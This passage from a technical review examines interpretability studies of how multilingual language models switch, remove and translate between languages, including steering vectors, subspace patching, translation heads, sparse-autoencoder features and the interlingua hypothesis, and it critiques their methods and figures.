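Srivastav says the steered text preserves the meaning, but his scores measure only language, repetition and variety, and some of his examples suggest that the meaning can change. Given a Chinese news item about Bob Dylan's Nobel Prize, Qwen normally replied in Chinese that Dylan had won the prize but that the committee had not given up on contacting him, as the item claimed. After steering, it replied in English that the committee hadn't announced that he had won. In another example, the prompt was a sentence about a diabetes researcher. The original reply discussed the researcher, but the steered reply opened with a misspelled Spanish word and asked what the user's question was about.

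These replies are open-ended, so some variation would be normal even without a change of language. A fair test would compare steered replies with several unsteered ones, or use a task with a known correct answer.

Wong, Sajjad and Siddique (2026), in *LangFIR*, use such a task. Their prompt asks the model to translate an English sentence into "a target language" without naming one, so the shift has to determine the language. They multiply the share of outputs in the right language by BLEU, which measures how many word sequences a translation shares with a reference translation. Fluent French that doesn't translate the sentence therefore scores close to zero.

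Each shift combines a few sparse-autoencoder features that are active in the target language but not in sequences of random tokens. Across three models, three datasets and twelve languages, these shifts had the best average score, up to 2.7 points above the strongest alternative. The score multiplies a measure of language by a measure of meaning, so a high score requires getting both right, though a gain may not show which one improved. The result is good evidence that a shift can select a language without destroying the content. The model still does the translating, because the prompt includes an instruction to translate.

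### Ninety-two dimensions out of 4,096

Researchers can also replace part of a state with the corresponding part from another run, instead of adding the same vector to every state. Tang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) did this with Llama-3-8B in *In-Context Learning Operates as Concept Subspace Learning*, using translation prompts that never named a language. The examples paired English words with either French ones, such as "water → eau", or Spanish ones, and the model had to infer which language to use.

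They looked for directions in which the final token's state at layer 30, near the end of the model, varied with the expected answer. A subspace of 92 dimensions captured 98% of this shared variation. They then ran a Spanish prompt and copied in all or part of the state from a French prompt with the same English word. They counted a run as successful if the model produced the correct French word.

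| Part of the state copied | Correct French words | Share of the gap to an ordinary French prompt that it closed |
|---|---|---|
| All 4,096 dimensions | 52.6% | 72.0% |
| The 92-dimensional subspace | 29.6% | 40.5% |
| The other 4,004 dimensions | 0.7% | 1.0% |

The model produced the correct French word 73.0% of the time with an ordinary French prompt and almost never with the Spanish prompt. Copying only the 92 dimensions had 56% of the effect of copying the whole state, and copying the remaining dimensions had almost no effect, so the information that can redirect the answer is highly concentrated.

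It is less certain that the 92 dimensions hold information about language. This score does include meaning, because only the right French word counts. But the copied state came from a late layer, on a prompt about the same word. In experiments by Dumas and colleagues with other models, the state at the final position already contained both the language and the concept by the late layers. The 92 dimensions could therefore hold much of the answer, "eau", and not just an instruction to use French. Tang and colleagues selected those dimensions for their relationship to the answers, which makes this more likely.

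In a separate test, copying the subspace redirected 65% to 67% of predictions from one language to the other, much more than the 29.6% in the table. Tang and colleagues suggest that the remaining gap in accuracy comes from information about the word itself, which lies outside the subspace. Copying the 92 dimensions from a French prompt about a different word would test this. If they encode only the language, copying them from a French prompt about "bread" into a prompt about "water" should still produce "eau".

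### Taking the language subspace out

Some researchers want to remove language information instead of changing it, in the hope that a model will reason equally well in every language. Punglia, Telwadkar and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, examined this idea with maths problems in eleven languages and four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. They estimated the language subspace in two ways:

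- Mean-SVD takes the mean state of each language and finds the directions in which the eleven means differ. There can be at most ten.
- DiffPCA takes each problem separately, subtracts the mean over its eleven translations, scales what is left to a standard length, and finds the main directions across all problems. It can return more than ten directions and can pick up differences that the language means average away.

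They then measured how much of the difference between a problem and its translation lay inside each subspace. The share was lowest in the models' middle layers. With ten-dimensional subspaces and problems from a second dataset, Mean-SVD captured 24.0% to 44.8% of the difference's squared length in those layers, and DiffPCA captured 29.6% to 46.2%. In two of the models, the ten directions of greatest overall variance captured more than Mean-SVD, although the researchers found those directions without using language labels.

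These figures also put an upper limit on how much a shift can remove. The ten Mean-SVD directions contain every difference between two language means, so a shift cannot remove anything outside them. On unseen problems from the original dataset, they captured 42% to 59% of the squared distance between translations at the layers where they captured least, so even the best shift would leave roughly half of it there. The best shift removed a similar share, 46%, in Mathewson's figures for isolated words in a translation model, despite the different models and texts.

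Removing the subspace didn't remove the information about language either. A classifier trained on the original states did much worse after the removal, with accuracy as low as 24% in one model. But a new classifier trained on what remained identified the language at least 99.7% of the time. Information about language is therefore spread well beyond those ten directions, even though they had a large influence on the original classifier.

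#### Better answers in the wrong language

Punglia and colleagues then edited Qwen2.5-7B while it read each problem, weakening the language component in layers 10 to 19 and strengthening it in layers 20 to 27. They tested 37 versions of the edit on 250 problems in each language. The table compares the unedited model with two of these versions, the one that gave the most correct answers and the one that gave the most correct answers written in the problem's language.

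| Edit | Correct | In the right language | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.80% | 99.82% | 62.62% |
| Ten dimensions, at half strength | 65.75% | 80.58% | 53.82% |
| One dimension, at full strength | 64.47% | 99.31% | 64.22% |

The ten-dimensional edit preserved the mathematical content of the answers but changed the language of many of them. Only three of the 37 versions improved on the unedited model when answers had to be both correct and in the right language. The best gained 1.6 points, which may be partly luck because the researchers selected it on the same problems they used for the final score.

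A change of language can raise accuracy without any edit inside the model. When the researchers replaced the worked examples in the prompt with English ones but kept the problem in its original language, Qwen2.5's accuracy rose by 1.8 percentage points, while the share of answers in the original language fell by 65 points. The ten-dimensional edit may therefore work by shifting the model toward a language in which it does maths better, rather than by separating its reasoning from language.

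### Rotating states towards English

In the largest test of a rotation in a running model, Ahmad and colleagues asked eight models, with 3 to 70 billion parameters, to judge 1,500 factual claims in eight languages as TRUE or FALSE. The claims come from 18 templates about topics such as borders, official languages and twin cities, although the researchers present the work as a contribution to fact-checking news. One of the false claims is "Croatia shares border with Bulgaria".

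Each claim's score is how strongly the model favours TRUE over FALSE. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen true claim scores higher than a randomly chosen false one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. The models' average AUROC was 0.870 in English and 0.823 in the other seven languages, a gap of 0.046 when calculated from the unrounded averages.

Their method, RoSh, fits a Procrustes map, with a shift, from each language to English, using the paired states for 750 of the claims but not their truth labels. It applies the map at up to three layers, at the position where the model is about to answer. A search then uses the truth labels to pick the layers that most improve the AUROC on those 750 claims.

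On the other 750 claims, the average gap fell to 0.011. Ahmad and colleagues report that RoSh closed 75% of the gap on average, counting the gap as 100% closed for any model that scored higher than it did in English. Llama-3B's score in Arabic rose from 0.523, which is close to chance, to 0.841. More than two-thirds of the total improvement came from the two smallest models. The six larger models started with much smaller gaps and gained between 0.010 and 0.027.

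The 75% figure is probably too high because the average for DeepSeek-67B seems to leave out Arabic, the model's worst language. The model's seven scores before the correction average 0.830, but the summary gives 0.861, which is the average of the other six. With Arabic included, RoSh closes about 22% of that model's gap instead of 80%. The average English advantage across the eight models then becomes about 0.050, and the share of the gap that RoSh closes falls from 75% to about 68%.

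#### What the shift and the rotation contribute

Ahmad and colleagues also ran each part separately, along with several controls. The scores are averages over the seven languages other than English.

| Operation | AUROC |
|---|---|
| None | 0.820 |
| Shift and rotation | 0.853 |
| Rotation alone | 0.844 |
| Shift alone | 0.834 |
| Random shift of the same length | 0.819 |
| Unrestricted linear map | 0.786 |
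| Random rotation | 0.658 |
| Rotation fitted on shuffled pairs | 0.621 |

The shift alone gave 43% of the full gain and the rotation alone gave 74%. These add up to more than 100% because the effects overlap. The shift helps because the edited state still passes through nonlinear layers. If the answer depended on a single direction in that state, a shift would change every claim's score by the same amount and leave the ranking unchanged.

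In all eight models, the rotation fitted on correct pairs beat all three rotations fitted on shuffled pairs, so the correct pairing matters. If it made no difference, this result would occur one time in four for a single model, but only about once in 65,000 for all eight, assuming the models are independent.

However, the comparison exaggerates the benefit of the fitted rotation. The shuffled and random rotations scored far below the unedited models, so they damaged the states. A random rotation sends a state in an arbitrary direction, which later layers can't be expected to handle. A fairer control would use a random rotation that moves the states no further than the fitted one.

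The full method scores 0.853 and the shift alone scores 0.834, and this difference is the best measure of what the rotation adds. The gain is modest but useful, and it is in addition to the effect of the shift, which many of the map-fitting studies didn't test separately. Some of the gain could come from the layer search, because the researchers chose the layers for the full method and ran the controls at the same layers.

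They abandoned an earlier version of the method, which added a single language vector, partly because it failed the shuffled control in four of six models. If that vector was a difference of means, the method had to fail this control, because shuffling doesn't change the vector.

#### Is it a change of coordinates?

Ahmad and colleagues argue that the models contain information that their answers don't reflect. A linear classifier trained on the middle layers reached 0.910 in languages other than English, much better than the models' own answers. Since RoSh is reversible, it can't add or delete information, so they conclude that the improvement it brings must come from turning existing information towards the directions that the output step uses.

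A rotation can be reversed, but it can still reduce noise. It can move a distracting component into a direction that later layers don't use, which has the same effect on the answer as deleting the component.

RoSh also raised some scores above the model's English level. Mistral-7B's score on Portuguese claims rose from 0.646 to 0.896, compared with 0.834 on the same claims in English. If RoSh only moved Portuguese states to where the English ones lie, the two languages should score about the same. The edit may combine better alignment with some other benefit, such as making the correct answer easier to read from the model's states. Applying the same label-based search for helpful edits to English claims would show how much of the improvement is unrelated to language.

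### Does orthogonality do the work?

The unrestricted linear map scored 0.786, below the 0.820 of the unedited models. Ahmad and colleagues take this as evidence that the orthogonality constraint "carries the result". The constraint may help because the languages are related by a rotation, or only because a rotation is easier to estimate from a few pairs.

The second explanation is very plausible, because 750 pairs are far too few to determine an unrestricted map in these models. The researchers explain the map's failure the same way. They also prove that their unrestricted map sets to zero every part of a state outside the directions covered by the 750 training states.

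Their measurements suggest that this deletion isn't the main problem. In the two models they checked, those 750 states covered at least 98.3% of the squared length of a new state, so the map could delete at most 1.7%. They attribute the rest of the damage to the map stretching and shrinking the directions it did cover.

The small number of pairs also leaves the rotation undetermined, but this has little effect. For a model with 4,096 dimensions, the set of equally good rotations has about 5.6 million degrees of freedom. The researchers refitted the rotation for two models, choosing the one closest to leaving the states unchanged, and the AUROC moved by less than 0.001. This is good evidence that RoSh's results don't depend on which of these rotations is chosen, but it doesn't show that a well-estimated unrestricted map would fail.

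To test that, the researchers would need to vary the number of pairs and the penalty on large weights. They used a single penalty, set to 1% of the average variance per direction. The form of the penalty also matters, because ridge regression shrinks uncertain directions towards zero, while the natural fallback between two languages in the same model is to leave the state unchanged. A map that shrank towards the identity instead might avoid much of the damage while still allowing some stretching.

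Zhou and colleagues' experiments on separately trained models offer some support for the constraint, because rotations found more translations than affine maps even with several pairs per dimension. But the gap was small, so the much worse result with 750 pairs was probably due mainly to poor estimation, though a rotation may have a smaller advantage of its own.

INCLINE (Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses the kind of map that failed in this control. According to Ahmad and colleagues, it fits a matrix for each layer by least squares on parallel sentences and applies it while the model runs. Ahmad and colleagues did not test INCLINE itself, and a different number of pairs, another penalty or a weaker edit could change the outcome. The score of 0.786 is therefore only a reason for caution with small samples.

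The researchers compared RoSh with latent-space intervention, which trains small neural networks to align languages. On a benchmark of factual knowledge, RoSh raised average accuracy in three models by 5.6 percentage points, while the other method's developers had reported a gain of 0.4 points. The two results come from different test splits with different starting scores, so their ratio is unreliable. RoSh's gain still shows that it can help on facts outside the original 1,500 claims.

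### A correct verdict is not a translation

RoSh can work with a much less precise map than translation requires. To correct a verdict, it only has to put true claims on one side of a boundary and false ones on the other. The edited state of a false Arabic claim about Croatia could land near the English state of a different false claim, and the answer would still be right. A translation would have to preserve which country the claim is about, along with the rest of the sentence's meaning.

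The position of the edit makes the task easier too. RoSh changes only the state from which the model answers, after the model has read the Arabic text without any correction, and the answer words are TRUE and FALSE in every language. In the middle layers, that state may contain more information about the answer than about the wording of the claim.

The steering experiments have almost the opposite limitation, because they change the language of whole sentences but leave the choice of words to the model. None of these methods converts the hidden states of a French sentence into English ones and then checks that the model continues as it would after the English sentence. That experiment would need a way to handle differences in length and word order, since the fifth token of a French sentence often doesn't correspond to the fifth token in English.

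## Attention heads, neurons and features used in translation

A shift can make a model answer in French, but the attention heads and feed-forward neurons in each layer still determine which French words it uses. Attention heads bring in information from other tokens, while feed-forward neurons process each token separately. Researchers can find out what each component contributes to a translation by removing it or by copying its output from one run to another.

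### Choosing the language and keeping the meaning

Lasnier, Zebaze and colleagues (2026), in *Translation Heads*, looked for the attention heads that models rely on to translate whole sentences. They used prompts with five example translations and no instruction, and spoiled the examples in two ways:

- To find "language heads", they replaced each example translation with a correct translation into some other language. The examples then no longer revealed the target language.
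- To find "translation heads", they replaced each one with an unrelated sentence in the right language. The examples then no longer showed that the output should match the input.

Each head's output was averaged over many unspoiled prompts, and this average was inserted into a run with a spoiled prompt. The head's score is the resulting gain in the log-probability of the correct next token. Because a sentence has many tokens, the gain was measured at the position where the spoiled and unspoiled prompts led to the most different predictions.

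The experiments covered Gemma 3, Qwen 3 and Llama models, and translation between English and ten other languages in both directions. Five to ten heads, about 1% of the total, had a large effect, and these were mostly the same in all 20 directions. In Gemma-3-12B, the overlap between the top 5% of language heads and the top 5% of translation heads (heads in both sets divided by heads in either) was 0.13. The two sets are therefore mostly separate, though each shares 23% of its members with the other, compared with 5% for random sets.

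To test whether these heads are sufficient, the researchers gave the model a sentence with no instruction or examples and added the average outputs of the top 1% of heads in each group to the residual stream. Gemma-3-12B translated about as well as it did with a written instruction. Its average BLEU score was 34.9, compared with 37.5 for a prompt with five examples, but the 34.9 seems to cover only translation out of English, which is harder.

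The table shows the effect of adding only one group's vectors, and of removing one group from a model that did have an instruction.

| | Adding only this group | Removing it, from English | Removing it, into English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language heads | French text, but sometimes just "Vrai" ("True") | Quality collapses and the output mixes languages | Quality declines gradually and the output stays in English |
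| Translation heads | Good translations, but sometimes into Chinese or Spanish instead of French | Quality declines gradually, with poor translations and repetition of the source | Quality drops sharply and the output stays in English |

Removing 1% of the heads did substantial damage, but removing the same number of random heads did not. In one example, Gemma with its language heads removed began a sentence in French, switched to Spanish for "dióxido de carbono" and finished in English. The model can probably still produce English because English is its default.

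The printed examples don't all fit the general pattern. With only the language vectors, three of the five outputs were complete French translations, so a signal for French can sometimes be enough to trigger translation. In another example, the model reproduced the 30-word reference translation exactly, even with its translation heads removed. It may have memorised parts of FLORES-200, the public test set, which would make removing the heads look less harmful than it is.

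The vectors from the translation heads also worked across languages. Lasnier and colleagues combined the language vectors for one translation direction with the translation vectors from another, and translation quality stayed about the same except when Wolof was involved. The average output of the top translation head had a cosine similarity of 0.7 to 0.9 between most directions. The top language head's average outputs were highly similar mainly between directions with the same target language. Decoding that head's output into words gave "Québec" for French, and "Tanzania" and "Kenya" for Swahili, so its vector includes associations with places as well as the language.

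Averaging a head's output over many prompts removes the content of any particular sentence, so this method can find heads that signal "translate" or "French", but not heads that carry the meaning of "dog" to the position where the model writes "chien". This may be why Lasnier and colleagues didn't recover the heads that Liu and colleagues had linked to matching source and output words in a small Qwen model.

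*Exploring the Translation Mechanism of Large Language Models* (2025), an earlier study of single words, found heads that attend mainly to the words of the source text. Others attended to cues such as language names and colons, or spread their attention evenly. Lasnier and colleagues tested the earlier study's top five heads for English–Chinese translation in Llama-2-7B. Four met their criteria for language heads, but the head that the earlier study ranked most important had almost no effect in their test.

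### Function vectors from a single language pair

A translation function vector is also a sum of average head outputs. To choose the heads, *Exploring Language-Agnosticity in Function Vectors* shuffles the French words among the examples in an English–French prompt, then ranks heads by how much their average output from unshuffled prompts raises the probability of the correct answer.

Researchers built separate vectors from English–French, English–German and English–Spanish word pairs in three models with 2 to 3 billion parameters. They added each vector to prompts without examples and tested translation of 120 English words into ten languages, including Arabic, Hindi and Japanese. The correct translation moved up the model's ranking of next tokens in all ten languages. For "password", Llama-3.2-3B's probability for the Spanish "contraseña" rose by 21 percentage points, compared with about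 half a point each for the Chinese and Czech words.

The vectors from different language pairs have similar effects partly because they come from the same heads. All the pairs shared eight of their ten highest-ranked heads in Gemma-2-2B, seven in Llama-3.2-3B and six in Tiny Aya. Removing the vector's direction from the residual stream made correct translations less likely in other languages too, but changed accuracy on general benchmarks by at most one or two percentage points.

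The selection method favours finding the same heads across language pairs. Shuffling the French words breaks the translation pairs but leaves the examples in French, so the method does not pick out heads that only signal "French". It could still have found different heads for each language pair, so the overlap is evidence of a shared mechanism.

The improvement in rank is weaker evidence that the model would produce the translations. The researchers point out that a word's move from 10,000th to 5,000th place counts as a large gain, but the model would almost never choose a word ranked 5,000th.

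### Word order

A shift leaves the hidden states in their original order, so it can't by itself turn "green car" into "voiture verte". Later layers have to determine the word order. *Separating Syntax from Language* (2026) tests whether models determine word order separately from the language.

In one example, a prompt asks for "I saw the green car" in French and stops after "J'ai vu la". Another asks for "I saw the red chair" in Dutch and stops after "Ik zag de". French puts the noun first here, and Dutch the adjective. The researchers copied states from the Dutch prompt into the French one, one layer at a time, and observed the next word in Llama 3 8B:

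- Before layer 14, the model still answered "voiture" (French for "car").
- From layer 14, it answered "verte" (French for "green"), so only the word order had changed.
- From layer 17, it answered "groene" (Dutch for "green").
- From layer 19, it answered "rode" (Dutch for "red"), so the content had changed as well.

The table shows the largest increase in the probability of each type of answer for adjectives and nouns, averaged over all language pairs, with the layer where it occurred.

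| Model | New order only | New order and language | New order, language and content |
|---|---|---|---|
| mGPT | 0.02 (layer 7) | 0.12 (layer 12) | 0.23 (layer 19) |
| Aya Expanse | 0.10 (layer 11) | 0.52 (layer 19) | 0.65 (layer 31) |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.09 (layer 14) | 0.21 (layer 16) | 0.55 (layer 25) |

The researchers also tested the order of verbs and objects, and the position of modal verbs such as "must". They report that order came first, then language, then content in eight of nine combinations of model and construction. The exception was verb order in Llama 3 8B, which was settled at the same layer as language. But for two of mGPT's three constructions, the effect on order alone rounds to zero, so the position of order in the sequence means little. For the other two models, the sequence held in five of six cases.

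The change at layer 14 may be simpler than a choice of grammar. To output "verte" instead of "voiture", the model only needs to represent which English word to translate next. A stricter test would check whether the copied state also affects word order later in the sentence.

When Llama 3 translated "den roten Apfel" from German into French, the logit lens showed that its middle layers favoured English "apple" over "red", which matches French word order. English words in the middle layers therefore don't mean that the model first builds an English sentence.

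In both Llama 3 and Aya, one head influenced word order much more than the others in its layer. Replacing this head's output with its average from prompts in another target language changed predictions more when the two languages had different word orders, but it did not make the model noticeably more likely to answer in the other language. The effect was small, and in both models it disappeared when the original target language was German.

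The average outputs of this head were no more similar for languages with the same word order than for languages with different word orders. Languages can therefore share a component that handles word order without sharing a direction that represents it, and a similarity score between states would not reveal the shared component.

### Neurons that move states between languages

*The Transfer Neurons Hypothesis* proposes that some feed-forward neurons move hidden states from a language's own region into a shared space, and that others later move them back out. A neuron computes a number α from the current state and adds α times a fixed vector v to the residual stream. The researchers scored each neuron by how much it moved states towards a target c:

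score = average of cos(h + αv, c) − cos(h, c)

Here h is the state just before the feed-forward block. In layers 1 to 20, c was the centre of the shared space, calculated as the mean of parallel sentences in English and the other language. In layers 21 to 32, c was the mean of the other language alone. For each language, the researchers selected the 1,000 highest-scoring neurons of each type, about 0.2% of all neurons.

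The researchers then set the neurons that move states inwards to zero. This sharply reduced the gap in similarity between translated and mismatched sentence pairs, while zeroing 1,000 random neurons in the same layers had almost no effect. The next table shows how zeroing the neurons affected LLaMA3-8B's answers to factual questions that it had originally answered fairly well. The score measures how many words an answer shares with the correct one.

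| | Japanese | Dutch | Korean | Italian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original score | 0.66 | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| Change without inward neurons | −0.15 | −0.41 | −0.06 | −0.49 |
| Change without random neurons | −0.01 | −0.03 | −0.01 | −0.04 |

The neurons clearly matter, but the pattern doesn't fit the proposed explanation very well. Dutch and Italian sentences start closest to the English ones, so they should depend least on being moved closer to them, yet their scores fell the most.

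Some of these neurons may instead be important for text in any language. Hidden states often share a large component, and a neuron that adds to it would move almost any sentence closer to the target c. The selected neurons also overlapped considerably between languages, with a score of 0.75 for Dutch and Italian and 0.39 for Japanese and Dutch. Removing the same neurons during English questions would help test this explanation. A better control would also use random neurons with outputs as large as the selected neurons'.

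The researchers call the combined effect a "parallel shift" because each neuron adds a fixed vector multiplied by a coefficient, α. But α depends nonlinearly on the current state, so two words in the same sentence can move in different directions, which a single shift doesn't allow.

### Language features and shared features

A single neuron often responds to several unrelated things. Sparse autoencoders, which Verma and colleagues also used, try to separate them. From a hidden state x, they compute a larger set of features f and a reconstruction x̂:

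f = ReLU(W₁x + b₁)

x̂ = W₂f + b₂

Training makes x̂ close to x while keeping most entries of f at zero. Each entry measures how active one feature is, and the matching column of W₂ is that feature's direction in the residual stream.

Deng, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Language-Specific Features in Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, applied sparse autoencoders to two Gemma 2 models and Llama-3.1-8B. They scored each feature by its average activity in one language minus its average activity in nine others. For most languages, one feature scored clearly higher than the rest.

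Removing the directions of a language's top two features from the residual stream made the model much worse at predicting text in that language but had much less effect on other languages. These features therefore affect the model's predictions as well as identifying the language.

The features also respond to the surrounding words. Deng and colleagues placed French and Korean nouns at the end of Spanish sentences. Compared with when the noun stood alone, the Spanish features were more active on it and the features for the noun's own language were less active. The change was larger for French nouns than for Korean ones. Verma and colleagues had earlier found that such units depend heavily on script.

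In some layers, removing both top French features did more damage than removing each one separately did in total. A plausible reason is that either feature can partly compensate for the loss of the other, which would mean that the language signal is not confined to one direction. In six layers of Gemma 2 2B, the second French feature was also among the top two for Spanish, so part of what looks like a French direction may be common to Romance languages.

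Other features seem to represent grammar across languages. Brinton, Brinkmann and colleagues (2026), in *The Interlingua Hypothesis*, describe an earlier study that two of them worked on. It found that models share representations of grammatical concepts even between very different languages, and that changing these representations predictably affects both ordinary text and translation.

### The interlingua hypothesis

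An interlingua is a representation of meaning that belongs to no particular language. Brinton and colleagues propose that models translate largely by converting a sentence into such a representation and generating the translation from it, using the same mechanisms they use for text in one language. The researchers tested three predictions of this hypothesis.

#### Predicting translation quality

If the hypothesis is right, translation quality should depend on how well the model handles each language, with little that is specific to the pair. Brinton and colleagues predicted the BLEU score for each source language S and target language T from the model's scores on exam-style questions in the two languages:

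BLEU(S, T) = β₀ + β₁ × score(S) + β₂ × score(T)

This explained 74% of the variance in Llama-3.1-8B and 51% in Aya-23-8B. Adding the product of the two scores improved the fit by at most 0.2 percentage points.

The product of the two languages' scores is a poor test for mechanisms that serve a particular language pair, such as Spanish to Portuguese, because it ignores which languages the scores belong to. A more informative statistical model gave every language its own effect as a source and as a target. It explained 93% of the variance in Llama and 88% in Aya, which leaves little variance for effects of particular pairs to explain. But a language model with a separate mechanism for every pair could produce the same pattern if each mechanism worked better when both languages had more training data.

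#### Removing heads

The second prediction is that translation and tasks in a single language depend on some of the same components. To find heads that matter for translation, Brinton and colleagues kept a correct translation fixed and changed the source sentence in the prompt. They then estimated how much each head contributed to the model's preference for that translation when the source matched it. Because only the source sentence changes, this method can find heads that carry that sentence's content, which the averages in *Translation Heads* remove.

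In Llama, the most important heads were in layers 13 and 14. The most widely shared heads ranked in the top 20 for all 56 translation directions between eight languages. Removing the top ten heads for a target language lowered BLEU about twice as much as removing random heads from the same layers. It also weakened the model's preference for correct answers to exam-style questions more than random removal did.

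The evidence that translation heads are also used for grammar is much weaker. Brinton and colleagues measured how strongly the models preferred grammatical sentences to ungrammatical ones. Removing the translation heads lowered this preference by 0.092 in Llama and 0.026 in Aya, compared with 0.069 and 0.045 for random heads. The preference fell in all eight languages, which they emphasise, but removing random heads also lowered it in seven. The results therefore don't support their conclusion that the translation heads overlap with those used for grammar.

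#### Learning Xhosa without translations

If translation relies on general language ability, training on text in a single language should improve a model's translations. Brinton and colleagues trained two models on 100 million tokens each. The monolingual data was 80% Xhosa and 20% English, French and German, with no paired translations. The parallel data consisted of Xhosa–English sentence pairs. The table gives BLEU scores.

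| Direction | Model | Before | After monolingual training | After parallel training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xhosa to English | Llama-3.1-8B | 16.84 | 24.81 | 24.88 |
| Xhosa to English | TinyAya-3B | 23.46 | 26.64 | 27.80 |
| English to Xhosa | Llama-3.1-8B | 1.39 | 2.49 | 4.25 |
| English to Xhosa | TinyAya-3B | 2.47 | 4.00 | 3.79 |
| French to English | Llama-3.1-8B | 43.27 | 42.28 | 38.87 |

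Training on monolingual text improved translation into English 99% as much as training on parallel text did in Llama, and 73% as much in TinyAya. This is good evidence that a model can connect a language it knows poorly to what it already knows without further examples of translation.

For translation into Xhosa, training on monolingual text gave Llama only 38% of the gain it got from parallel data, and all the scores remained very low. The experiment is therefore better evidence about reading Xhosa than about writing it. The parallel data may also be a weak standard of comparison, since training on it made Llama noticeably worse at translating French.

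Brinton and colleagues expect models to have mechanisms specific to translation in addition to an interlingua, and suggest that parallel training may strengthen these mechanisms. They also allow that models may need translated text in their original training data to develop shared representations.

The function-vector results support a mixture of mechanisms. Removing the translation direction hardly affected performance on general benchmarks, but removing the heads found by Brinton and colleagues also affected performance on exam questions. This difference makes sense if the function vector mainly causes the model to translate, while the heads carry content that is also used in other tasks.

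### Where a linear map could fit

A single linear operation can account for some of these steps. Language vectors and translation vectors are both shifts, and together they can replace a written instruction. But because they are the same for every sentence, they can't supply the content of a particular sentence.

A head that carries content could still use a linear map. Apart from a rescaling step, its output at position i is

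outputᵢ = sum over tokens j of aᵢⱼ × hⱼM

where hⱼ is the state of token j, M is a fixed matrix, and aᵢⱼ is the attention that position i gives to token j. If the head attends only to "dog", its output is the state of "dog" multiplied by M. The nonlinear step is computing the attention weights, which determine the word that the head reads. This lets a model translate "car" before "green" in French and "green" before "car" in Dutch, even with the same matrix.

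A single affine map applied separately to each English token can't replace the whole computation that produces a translated sentence, because it can't reorder the tokens or combine several of them. A map between the model's encodings of English and French sentences could still exist.

An experiment could separate how a model selects a source word from how it converts that word into the target language. Researchers could record the attention weights while a model translates "the green car" into French, then hold them fixed and change "car" to "chair". If the model writes "chaise", it can convert the new word without recomputing the attention weights. They could then replace the feed-forward blocks with affine approximations fitted on other nouns to test whether the conversion is close to linear.
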